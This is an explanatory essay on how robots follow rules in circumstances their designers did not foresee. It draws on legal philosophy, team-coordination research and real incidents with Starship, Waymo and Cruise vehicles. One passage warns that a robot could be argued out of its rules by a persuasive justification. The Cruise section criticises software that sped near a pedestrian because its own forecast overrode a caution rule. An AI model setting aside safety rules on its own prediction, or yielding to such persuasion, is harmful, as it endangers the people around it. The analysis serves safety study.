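# Norm-following in human–robot teams when circumstances are unforeseen

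## Rules, their purposes and joint work with robots

In research on robots that work beside people, norm-following means acting by the standards of conduct that those people hold one another to. This research draws on the philosophy of law, psychology and the study of teams. Norm-following becomes difficult in circumstances that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. A robot may then follow a rule exactly and cause the kind of harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

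In an invented example, a hospital delivery robot has the rule "stop when a person is within one metre and wait until the way is clear". The rule works well on an ordinary day. But when staff are evacuating a corridor and the robot is standing in the only route out, someone is always within a metre of it, so it stays where it is and everyone behind it has to squeeze past. The people who wrote the rule were thinking of busy corridors. The evacuation is an unforeseen circumstance, meaning a situation they did not consider and for which they wrote no exception.

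### Norms, rules and why they misfit

A norm is a standard of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a stricter working definition, in which a norm is an instruction to perform or avoid a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community both follow it and demand that others do. This demand separates a norm from a habit. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but people do insist that others queue at the counter. Norms also depend heavily on the setting. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms in their answers were specific to the scene.

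A rule is a norm put into words, stating what someone must, may or must not do under given conditions. The letter of a rule is what its words literally require, which can differ from its purpose, the outcome it is meant to achieve or prevent. In the corridor, the letter of the rule requires the machine to stop at one metre and wait. The purpose is presumably to keep the machine from hitting people, but this is an inference because the wording includes no reason.

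The letter of a rule can differ from its purpose because rules are general. A command can deal with a single event, but a rule has to cover a whole class of events, which its author must identify by some feature that others can recognise. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), which summarises the theory in Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, uses the minimum driving age as an example. Its purpose is to let only responsible people drive, and turning sixteen is an imperfect proxy for being responsible. The age limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose does not, such as careful fifteen-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases its purpose does cover, such as reckless adults.

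The robot's rule, like most rules, is too strict in some situations and too lax in others. It requires the robot to stay still during an evacuation, when standing still is dangerous, but allows it to keep moving while a child runs towards it from two metres away.

Schauer notes that people react differently to narrowing a rule and to stretching it. A restaurant that admits a well-behaved guide dog despite its "no dogs" rule seems to take a small liberty. One that stretches the rule to keep out bears and pigs seems to claim more authority, because it is adding to what the rule's author laid down. He warns that this impression depends on which mistakes by officials one fears more. The robot examples support his warning. Stretching the stop rule to cover the running child only makes the robot more cautious, but narrowing it for the evacuation sets a heavy machine moving among people, so narrowing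 will cause most of the worry.

Aristotle described the underlying problem in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. All law is universal, he argues, but for some matters no universal statement is correct. Lawgivers therefore write rules that are usually right, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the lawgiver. When a case does not fit the rule, he says, the right course is to supply what the lawgiver would have put into the law had he known of the case. He calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

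This is still the most natural account of what a sensible person does with a rule that fits a case badly, but it is hard to put into practice. One has to recognize that the rule-maker overlooked the case, rather than considered it and accepted the result, and know the rule-maker's aims well enough to say what he would have added. Aristotle also says that the equitable person tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side. Someone who bends rules only to his own disadvantage is easier to trust with that discretion. For the same reason, a robot that broke its stop rule to let people out would be easier to trust than one that broke it to finish its delivery on time.

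### The park, the truck and the sleeping passenger

In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about how much the words of a rule can settle without appeal to its purpose. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids roller skates, bicycles, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. In the penumbra, the words do not determine the answer, and someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

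Fuller (1958) challenged the core in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replying that readers of a rule look for the objective of the whole provision rather than work from the standard meanings of single words. His counterexample was a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Fuller also imagined a statute that punishes sleeping in any railway station with a five-dollar fine. A tired passenger who nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train breaks this statute, even though it is aimed at people who would use the station as a home.

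Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller's station example is better than his truck example, because the passenger is clearly asleep, while one can dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. He also thinks that Fuller's examples undermine Fuller's own view of language, since they have force only if the words of a rule mean something before anyone asks about its purpose. Had the patriots wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have seen a conflict with the rule. The letter of a rule is therefore separate from its purpose, and the two conflict in the truck example.

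Sometimes a new situation makes a rule's words unclear. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes, at which point nobody knows what to call it. More often, Schauer observes, the words stay clear but following them gives a bad result. The corridor is an example, because a nurse at arm's length is a person within one metre on any reading. Better sensors or a better grasp of English would only help the robot obey its rule more exactly, and the exit would stay blocked.

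In later work, Hart conceded that a legal system could mark off the core of a rule by its purpose, though he did not think that law as such had to work that way. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) uses experiments to study the separate question of how readers actually weigh text against purpose.

### When a rule stops being a rule

Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* that following a rule means giving its words some weight of their own, even if its purpose is what people care about. Suppose someone checks every case against the purpose and follows the rule only where the two agree. That person would make the same decisions without the rule. They are treating it as a rule of thumb, a convenient summary of what the purpose usually recommends.

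As Schauer defines it, a rule in the full sense gives a reason to act even in cases where it covers too much or too little for its purpose. He calls this entrenchment, meaning that the generalisation is not easily set aside in favour of the reasons behind it. Anyone who takes rules seriously therefore accepts in advance that they will sometimes do the wrong thing, judged by the rule's own purpose.

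In a review of Schauer's *Playing By the Rules*, DeCew (1994) identifies two main defences of following rules despite the drawbacks. The first is distrust of the decision-maker. Every way of deciding produces errors, and a crude rule is safer when the decision-maker's bias, ignorance or confusion would do more damage. The second is stability, which Schauer links to the allocation of power. A decision-maker free to take everything into account has authority over everything, and a rule keeps some of that authority with whoever wrote it. Schauer adds that nobody has the mental capacity to consider everything all the time.

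Both defences carry over to robots with little change. Whether to entrench the stop rule depends on whether a robot would do more harm by obeying it in cases it does not fit or by wrongly concluding that a case does not fit. A hospital could reasonably trust the one-metre threshold more than a robot's judgement about whether an evacuation is under way. Which harm is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between robots and between buildings.

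Schauer describes what he calls rule-sensitive particularism, a middle way between pure rule-following and pure case-by-case judgement. The decision-maker looks for the best result in each case but also weighs the value of having a rule. Schauer treats all three approaches as points on a continuum. He thinks that in the legal systems he knows best, certain rules have presumptive force, meaning that they normally decide the matter but are not conclusive. A departure from such a rule, meaning an act against its letter that serves its purpose or a more important norm, is possible but needs a stronger justification than a slightly better outcome.

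Schauer's main defences do not include predictability. He grants that it matters but holds that a system with revisable rules could supply it too. DeCew's review records Jonathan Adler's remark that a rule creates expectations, so people may have a right to complain when someone breaks it, even if the breach does not harm the rule's purpose. This gives predictability more weight, and it matters much more where people and machines move through the same corridor than in a courtroom.

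### Joint activity and common ground

In joint activity, what each party does depends on what the others do. *Toward an Ontology of Regulation* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2007) gives conversation, dancing, driving on a busy highway and military operations as examples. The paper discusses mixed teams of people, software agents and robots, and its central claim is that groups create rules, customs and other constraints largely so that members can anticipate one another.

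A porter pushing a bed towards the delivery robot has to choose a side before the robot has done anything, so she can choose well only if she has a fair idea of what it will do. If she knows that it always stops at one metre, she can aim for the gap on its left and keep walking. If the robot instead picks whatever move looks best at each moment, it might pick a move that is better in isolation, but she might still run into it because she had planned around a different one. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint activity depends on mutual predictability.

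A rule helps the other party only if they know about it. It has to be part of what Feltovich and colleagues, borrowing a term from the linguist Herbert Clark, call common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity share and know they share. If nobody has told the porter about a one-metre threshold in the robot's software, the threshold makes the robot consistent but does not help her on the first day. After a month of watching the robot stop, she may not need to be told. Feltovich and colleagues call this coordination by precedent, in which expectations grow out of the work itself, and they list it alongside explicit agreement, convention and situations that make the next move obvious.

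Common ground enables a team to coordinate, but its members' willingness to do so comes from what Feltovich and colleagues call the Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to support the joint work. Members commit to staying predictable, repairing misunderstandings and, where necessary, relaxing their own short-term goals for the sake of the group's longer-term ones. The last commitment is relevant to a robot that has a delivery to make and a crowd behind it.

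Johnson, Feltovich and Bradshaw (2008), in *Human-Robot Coordination through Dynamic Regulation*, point out that human teams reassign roles, make exceptions and waive obligations as their needs change, and they want human–robot teams to have the same flexibility. A team can be both flexible and predictable as long as its members signal changes to one another in time for the others to act on them.

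Which rules apply also depends on what the parties think they are doing. Feltovich and colleagues give the example of a couple walking slowly through a house, looking at the doors and windows. The couple may be thinking of buying the house or of robbing it, and quite different rules apply in each case. The alarm changes the rules in the corridor in the same way. Before it sounds, the people and the robot are on separate errands and only have to avoid one another. Afterwards, the people share a single goal. A robot that registers only distances to nearby bodies cannot tell the two situations apart.

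### Three senses of "norm"

The word "norm" covers several things that a robot's designers could easily confuse. Feltovich and colleagues separate three, using traffic on a highway.

| Sense | On the highway | In the invented corridor |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | The speed of the surrounding traffic, perhaps ten above the posted limit in dry weather and lower in snow | Staff brush past the robot, which stops briefly and then moves on |
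| What people tolerate | How far a driver can stray from that speed before others sound their horns or call the police | A blocked doorway for a few seconds |
| What is formally laid down | The posted limit, with the motor vehicle code and the courts behind it | "Stop when a person is within one metre and wait until the way is clear" |

When it snows on a highway, drivers slow down and become less patient with anyone who does not, but the posted speed limit stays the same. People mostly rely on these informal standards and turn to the formal one when they break down. Feltovich and colleagues also note that people accept some breaches of the limit, such as speeding to get an accident victim to hospital, and that officials can allow for such cases if their own instructions are not too rigid. Writing every such allowance into the rule beforehand is harder, because each qualification tends to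 require another.

These senses do not fully match the definition from Malle and colleagues. A speed limit that nearly every driver exceeds is not a norm under their definition, because too few people follow it, but it is still a norm in the formal sense, and drivers can be fined for breaking it. The difference matters in practice for a robot because its designers can copy the formal rule from a document, while what people do and what they will tolerate are mostly unwritten. In the corridor, the evacuation has changed those unwritten norms. A pause that staff would have forgiven an hour earlier now holds up everyone trying to leave, although the wording of the robot's rule has not changed.

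## How following a rule literally defeats its purpose

In the evacuation, the delivery robot's stop rule applies in a case its purpose doesn't cover. Following a rule literally can also defeat its purpose when the rule misses a harmful case, depends on a condition that no longer holds, or conflicts with another rule. A default such as stopping, which is harmless on an ordinary day, can do a lot of harm when many robots stop at once or when a robot stops while pressing on someone.

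Several of the examples below come from *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023), an article in *AI Magazine*. Arnold and Scheutz define the "spirit" of a norm as the often unstated criteria for how to follow it as circumstances change. They illustrate the idea with hypothetical robots in a grocery shop, at a public crosswalk and in a hospital hallway. The crosswalk scenario draws on a real incident in Pittsburgh. The scenarios show what kinds of failure are possible, but they are not experiments and do not show how often such failures happen.

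### Five ways for letter and purpose to separate

The shop scenario includes a mild case of over-inclusion. The rules for a cleaning robot may keep it out of some areas even when someone calls it there. Suppose that one boundary exists to keep the robot from obstructing customers at the tills, and that a jar of oil breaks a metre beyond it after closing time. With no customers to obstruct, the robot could cross harmlessly, but the rule still forbids it, so the oil stays on the floor. Failures like this are a normal consequence of having rules, as Schauer argues, and most of them do little harm.

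A rule that misses a harmful case can do much more damage. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), a bulletin from the US workplace safety institute, describes the death of a die-casting operator that July. A safety rail ran along two sides of the robot's working area, and its entry point had an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. The operator apparently climbed over, through or around the rail. The system had no other means of detecting him, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The interlock used an open gate as a proxy for a person within reach, so it could not protect anyone who entered another way.

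Under-inclusion can also go unnoticed, because nobody has broken a rule. Arnold and Scheutz describe a shopper who takes twelve giant cases of bottles through a "12 items or less" lane. The people behind her roll their eyes but cannot point to a violation. Arnold and Scheutz observe that people who follow rules this literally tend to meet vague disapproval and a loss of trust, rather than a reprimand or a fine. A robot would have difficulty learning from such reactions. Its mistake would not appear in a log of rule violations, so it would have to notice a sigh or a shaken head to learn that it had misunderstood.

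Other rules rely on an assumption that nearly always holds, and they fail when it doesn't. Drivers stop at a red light assuming it will eventually turn green. Arnold and Scheutz point out that the norm does not require anyone to keep waiting at a broken signal that never changes, or to refuse when a police officer waves them through. A robot with only the written rule would wait indefinitely. It would also have trouble detecting the problem, because at any moment a stuck red light looks exactly like a working one. To notice the fault, the robot needs something the rule doesn't include, either an expectation of how long a red light lasts or the ability to infer it from other drivers who have stopped waiting and begun to cross.

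Reading norms too literally can also make them conflict. In a hospital hallway, people expect anyone they speak to to stop and reply, but they also expect one another to keep the way clear. If a visitor asks a delivery robot for directions and the robot follows the first norm literally, it will stop in the middle of the traffic. Arnold and Scheutz say that this is a poor way of fulfilling a greeting norm. The robot could satisfy both norms by pulling over to the wall before it answered.

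In a true norm conflict, no available action satisfies every norm that applies. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a distracted pedestrian about to step in front of a truck. A robot must either push her or let the truck hit her. Most people would push, but they would be ranking the two norms, and neither norm includes a ranking. Settling a conflict can also have side effects. In the shop scenario, customers who see someone jump the queue may think they are entitled to do the same.

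Following a rule literally can also defeat its purpose when several robots do so at once. This is easy to overlook because each robot behaves acceptably on its own. Suppose a hospital tells its delivery robots to stop beside the nearest wall when the fire alarm sounds. One robot by a wall is easy to walk around, but eight that were waiting for the lift would form a barrier along the lobby just as people start to arrive. A test with a single robot would not reveal the problem. Driverless taxis in San Francisco caused a similar problem on a much larger scale when many of them stopped during a blackout.

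### Why stopping is not neutral

Stopping is the obvious default for a robot that has no good rule for its situation. The idea probably comes partly from ordinary software, where a program that halts with an error message usually leaves its user no worse off than before. A robot that stops in a public place is different because its body still takes up space.

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh. Her CityLab article (2019) describes a knee-high delivery robot sitting motionless on the far kerb cut, the ramp she needed to get off the road. The robot did not cross with the pedestrians or move when she reached it with the walk signal about to end. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She escaped by driving her chair up the full kerb next to the ramp,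 which is painful and could have left her stuck halfway.

The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported Ackerman's explanation that the robots wait in the ramp until they can cross. In a post that Food On Demand reproduced, she added that if the light changes before the robot senses that it is safe to cross, the person it is blocking has to stay in moving traffic. She was inferring the robot's rules from its behaviour, but Arnold and Scheutz interpret the incident in much the same way. They suggest that the norms of waiting for a clear signal and keeping a reasonable distance from people carry the unstated condition that the robot should not obstruct someone who has no other path.

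If that reading is correct, the robot followed its rule about when to cross but lacked a workable rule about where to wait. The Spoon's *Starship's Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident* reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had said earlier that month that a Starship robot blocked her on a sidewalk. The university paused the trial. Axios's *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* cites a Fast Company report that testing resumed after Starship adjusted its software. The problem was probably not very hard to fix, then, but the designers seem to have learned of it only after the robot had left someone in the road.

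The incident shows why standing still counts as an action for a physical robot. The robot blocked the one piece of pavement Ackerman needed while the traffic signal kept running, so a pause of a few seconds, which would have been harmless on an empty pavement, left her in front of traffic. Her choices also depended on the robot's. People start across a road expecting whoever is waiting on the far ramp to set off too, and they may be most of the way over before they can tell that the other isn't moving.

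Waiting can also produce a standoff. The disability rights lawyer Haben Girma, who travels with a guide dog, found a delivery robot in her path. She hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was, and her dog sat down (Girma, 2020). The robot was probably waiting for her to pass, so each was leaving the next move to the other. Two people would usually resolve this with a glance or a gesture, but a guide-dog user and a robot may have no shared signal.

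### When someone is already in contact with the robot

Industrial robots give the clearest example of a stop that does harm, because their arms can clamp a person. A 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who can recoil or pull away. In quasi-static contact, it can clamp part of the person's body against another object. Stopping the robot works well after a bump, but if the robot has clamped someone's hand, stopping prevents the pressure from rising and may leave the hand trapped.

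Many robot joints have brakes that hold the arm in position when the power goes off, since the arm might otherwise fall. During a rescue, these brakes can also hold the arm against the person it has trapped. In a Yamaha manual, the chapter *Freeing a person caught by the robot* tells rescuers to begin with the emergency stop, which cuts the power. If the joint has no brake, they can then push it away by hand. If it has one, the joint stays locked until they release the brake in a separate step, and the manual warns that a vertical axis will slide down when they do.

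Releasing the brakes is not always safe either. The ABB manual chapter *Emergency safety information* warns rescuers to first make sure that the arm's weight will not increase the load on the trapped person. People can move only small robots by hand, and a large one may need an overhead crane, which should be ready before anyone releases the brakes. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* describes robot arms with a friction clutch in each joint brake, so in an emergency someone can move a joint by pushing or pulling hard, without releasing the brake.

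The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, treats stopping a robot and moving it without power as separate matters. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which covers the robot itself, has one section on stopping functions and another on movement without drive power. It also lists movement without drive power among the contents of the instruction handbook, along with abnormal and emergency situations. Part 2, which covers complete installations, does the same and adds a clause on preventing people from becoming trapped inside the safeguarded space around the robot. An annex to the European edition, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), matches that clause and several others to the European Union's legal requirement on the risk of being trapped in a machine.

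In all three of the manuals' procedures, people carry out the rescue. The manufacturer gives them a way to move the robot once its power is off, and instructions for doing so without making the injury worse. None of the procedures requires the robot to recognise that it is holding someone and that its usual stop is now the wrong response. This is a useful precedent for robots outside factories, because it lets people deal with a harmful default without requiring the robot to judge anything. It depends on someone being there who knows the procedure and has the strength or equipment to carry it out.

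### The five ways in the corridor

The corridor robot's rule, to stop at one metre and wait until the way is clear, can fail in all five ways, and each failure suggests a different repair.

| What goes wrong | In the corridor | An obvious repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers a harmless case | A nurse sits at a desk half a metre from the robot's path, and the robot waits for her to leave | An exception for people who are seated and out of the way |
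| The rule misses a harmful case | The robot stops, as required, directly in front of a fire door | A further rule about where the robot may stop |
| A condition it took for granted fails | The way never becomes clear, because people keep arriving | A limit on how long the robot waits |
| It collides with another rule | The hospital also requires staff to keep escape routes free | A ranking of the two rules |
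| The default itself does harm | Several robots stop in the same stretch of corridor, or one stops while pressing a visitor against the wall | Coordination between the robots, and a way for people to push one aside |

The visitor against the wall is the worst of these cases. Because she is within one metre of the robot, it cannot back away from her if it follows its rule literally. The rule is meant to prevent the robot from hurting people, but here it would require the robot to keep hurting her.

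The repairs can also interfere with one another. A time limit gets the robot moving when the crowd does not thin out, but in an evacuation it would start a heavy machine among people who are hurrying and not looking at it. Ranking escape routes above the stop rule has the same effect unless the robot can find somewhere safe to go. Letting people push the robot aside avoids both problems and is close to what the makers of industrial arms do. But it also lets anyone wheel the robot away, which matters if it is carrying medicines.

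### Why adding exceptions does not end the problem

Suppose the hospital adds "unless the fire alarm is sounding" to the rule. The alarm also sounds during the weekly test, when the corridor is full of patients who are in no hurry, and it may sound because of a fire in another wing. Staff may have to clear the corridor because of a gas leak, with no alarm sounding. The hospital can write a clause for each case, but each clause will have doubtful cases of its own.

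Feltovich and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a handrail rule and the right to free speech. A company that requires everyone to hold the handrail on the stairs will soon want to exempt people who are carrying something with both hands. But those people are more likely than most to fall, so the exemption needs a condition about the size of the load or whether there is a lift. Free speech has a familiar exception for shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, but that exception can't apply when the theatre really is on fire. Someone then has to decide what to do about a person who shouts because she mistakenly thinks she smells smoke.

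Each qualification added to a rule can be specific or broad. A machine can check a specific one, such as "unless the alarm has sounded for thirty seconds", but it is another generalisation, so it can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive like the rule it qualifies. A broad one, such as "unless stopping would endanger someone", covers every case the rule's writers failed to foresee, but it hands the decision back to the robot, which the fixed threshold may have been meant to prevent. Writing more clauses only postpones the choice, because the last clause must also be either specific or broad.

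Arnold and Scheutz make a similar complaint about adding riders to a norm. They suggest that defining the boundary between a shop and the street to the inch might make a rule work less well than leaving the area in between vague. They also describe an exception that has its own exception. When paramedics carry a patient out through a library and the offices next to it, people along the way stop what they are doing and let them pass. But nobody expects this of an electrician in the utility room in the middle of a critical repair to the building's wiring.

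Artificial intelligence researchers face a similar difficulty, which the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem. In *Circumscription* (1980), he considered what a program would have to know to conclude that someone can cross a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible. One can keep adding conditions until the statement is almost impossible to use, and still think of another.

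McCarthy's problem concerns the conditions under which an action will succeed, while the hospital's concerns the conditions under which a rule should apply. Both lists are open-ended because more things can interfere than anyone can write down. A missing condition is easier to notice in McCarthy's case, since the boat does not cross if the oars are broken. When a robot obeys a rule it should have set aside, the error is harder to notice because the robot's compliance record may still be perfect.

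Exceptions are still useful. Arnold and Scheutz think that knowing the common ones is often part of being competent with a norm, as when a waiter sees that a diner is still eating and leaves the plate. A few well-chosen exceptions could prevent most of the awkward moments in a hospital corridor, and formal methods exist for writing them down. Exceptions help less in rare cases, which the people writing the rules are least likely to foresee and where, as in an evacuation, a mistake can do the most harm. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that robots will have to learn both explicit norms and the contexts in which those norms apply, and they consider most of that task unsolved.

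People can also exploit a broad exception. Arnold and Scheutz cite the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who in 1957 described how offenders justify breaking a norm, for example by claiming that nobody was hurt or that a higher loyalty required it. Someone with a convincing story could talk a robot out of its rules if it gives way whenever it is offered a more important purpose. This is a reason to prefer narrow, checkable exceptions, even though they will certainly miss some cases.

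### What restricting the robot leaves over

One reply is that designers can avoid most of these cases by choosing where the robot works. Industrial robotics has largely done so. The introduction to Part 2 of ISO's standard describes an industrial environment as workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and the people allowed in are working adults. A robot behind a fence will not encounter a wheelchair user at a crossing or a child running down a corridor. It does not have to handle queues, greetings or traffic lights, and its owners can train everyone who goes near it.

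There is a strong case for keeping people away from active robots, and for many jobs it is probably the right approach. Its main drawback is that people and robots cannot share the work. According to ISO's 2016 specification, factories have traditionally kept operators out of the area while a robot is active, so they often could not automate tasks that required human intervention.

Restrictions are also rules, and people sometimes bypass them. The operator who died in 1984 had fifteen years' experience of die-casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He had been instructed not to enter the robot's working range, and his fellow workers had warned him too. NIOSH thought that he had gone in to clear scrap metal from the floor, and that he believed the space behind the arm was safe. Workers on production lines regularly have reasons to enter a fenced area, and a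 fence won't keep them out when they do.

Some people have to go inside the barrier around a robot as part of their job. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, maintenance, repair, testing or setup. At those times the worker may be within the robot's reach, where the barrier no longer protects her. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to its standard that even at industrial sites, robot applications vary too much for the standard to list every significant hazard. Restriction reduces unforeseen circumstances, but those that remain tend to occur when someone is already close to the machine.

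Robots in a hospital are useful where people are, but managers could still confine delivery robots to service passages and their own lifts. On most days, the robots would meet only porters who are used to them. In a fire, however, people leave by whichever passage is open, and that may be the one the robots use.

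## Driverless cars in situations their rules did not foresee

Unlike hospital delivery robots, which can be kept in service passages on most days, robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) have to share the road with whoever is on it. They are probably the best-documented robots that work among the public, because their sensors record incidents in great detail and US regulators require their operators to report crashes. They also depend on remote assistance staff employed by robotaxi companies, who answer queries sent by a car or confirm its plan while the car still controls its own movement.

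In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars waited for confirmation before crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out, which added to the traffic jams. In October 2023, a Cruise car in the same city had failed in the opposite way when it moved off without waiting for anyone and dragged an injured woman along the road.

### The blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights at major intersections across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point, and described videos of Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

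Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where every driver stops and then takes a turn to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company post from three days after the blackout, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

Waymo attributed the delays to a separate rule about requesting help. A car at a dark signal sometimes requests a "confirmation check" from the company before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time, so many cars reached dark signals at once that the requests formed a backlog. Some cars waited for a reply, which added to the congestion on streets that were already full.

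The congestion grew bad enough that police officers had to direct traffic, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo then paused its service in the area. It had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves.

The cars therefore had the right rule for a dark signal, and a better understanding of its purpose would not have helped them. The problem was the rule about asking, which depended on someone being free to answer. That works when cars run into difficulties at different times, but in a blackout many cars ask at once.

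A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people answer requests from cars and each request takes half a minute, so together they can handle twenty a minute. At fifteen requests a minute, few cars wait long. At fifty a minute, the queue grows by thirty every minute, and after five minutes a car that sends a new request has 150 others ahead of it and will wait more than seven minutes.

Waymo set out to make its cars depend less on these checks. It began sending the whole fleet an update with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that the update was still rolling out.

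This should shorten the queue, but it gives up some of the caution the checks provided. Waymo's post mentions police officers directing traffic that day. A four-way stop is the wrong rule at a junction where an officer is doing so, and a car that crosses more decisively still has to detect the officer.

The figure of 7,000 is also limited because it counts only successful crossings. Waymo's post does not give the number of requests, the number of cars that waited or the length of the waits, so readers cannot work out how often the cars needed help. A second article in Fortune (2025) reported that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure. It also quoted Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who found the scale of the disruption concerning.

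### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a rival robotaxi service in San Francisco. After the 2023 crash, it commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on Cruise's dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to report on the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions than either firm.

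At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 19 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

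The Cruise car braked to a halt with the woman underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before its final stop.

This second movement followed from Cruise's post-collision protocol, under which a car's response depended partly on what it had hit and on which side. For a frontal collision like this one, the protocol required an emergency stop. For a side collision, which Cruise rated as less severe, the car was to pull over into the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is misleading, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

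Exponent's analysis makes it possible to separate what the car got wrong about its surroundings from what its rules then required.

| What was true | What the software registered | What followed under Cruise's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The car had hit a woman | It had hit an object that it could not reliably classify | It treated the object as a person |
| She was in front of the car | She was at its side | It chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
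| The car was already in the outermost lane | It was not yet in an acceptable place to stop | It moved off to find one |
| Her body was resisting the car's movement | The wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds | It stopped |

The second and third errors caused the dragging. The second occurred because the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had only the woman's raised leg in view when the car hit her, so the software put her in the wrong place. A mislabelled lane edge in the car's map caused the third. The failure to classify her as a pedestrian made no difference, because the protocol's cautious default was to treat anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The protocol had no equally cautious default for a mistake about where the person was.

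Better perception would probably have prevented the dragging, and so would a different rule. Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. A rule requiring it to wait would have prevented the dragging even though the car's estimate of the woman's position and the map were both wrong.

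The recall that followed covered 950 cars whose software might make them pull over after a collision when they should stay put, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation. Cruise told NHTSA that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October.

Koopman suggests that Cruise might have wanted its cars to move so quickly because robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in traffic and blocked streets, which brought bad publicity. If he is right, the designers had learned that stopped cars can do harm, but wrote a rule that gave too little weight to the danger of moving. The Cruise car lacked the safeguard of remote confirmation, which held up Waymo's cars in the blackout.

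Exponent and Koopman also disagree about the first impact. Exponent concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman cites a calculation in the same report showing that the car would have missed her entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. On the dragging, Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

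Koopman also criticizes how the Cruise car behaved in the seconds before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was walking across the Cruise car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He thinks this may have broken California's traffic law, which requires drivers to take care and slow down as necessary when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

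The software correctly predicted that she would leave the lane. But slowing down near a pedestrian also protects her from events that nobody has predicted, such as another car throwing her back. In Schauer's terms, the software treated the rule as a rule of thumb, to follow only when its own forecast supported doing so. A firmer rule is useful in cases like this.

Cruise employees considered the whole sequence too strange to design for, and some used phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. It is much easier to foresee that someone might be under a car after a collision than to foresee this particular chain of events, which would have been very hard. A rule about checking for a person under the car would not have needed to describe the events that led to it.

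### Emergency scenes and "edge cases"

Engineers use "edge case" to mean a rare situation at the limits of what a system can handle. Cruise's chief executive called the collision an edge case. In 2026, the US road-safety regulator said that emergency scenes are not edge cases.

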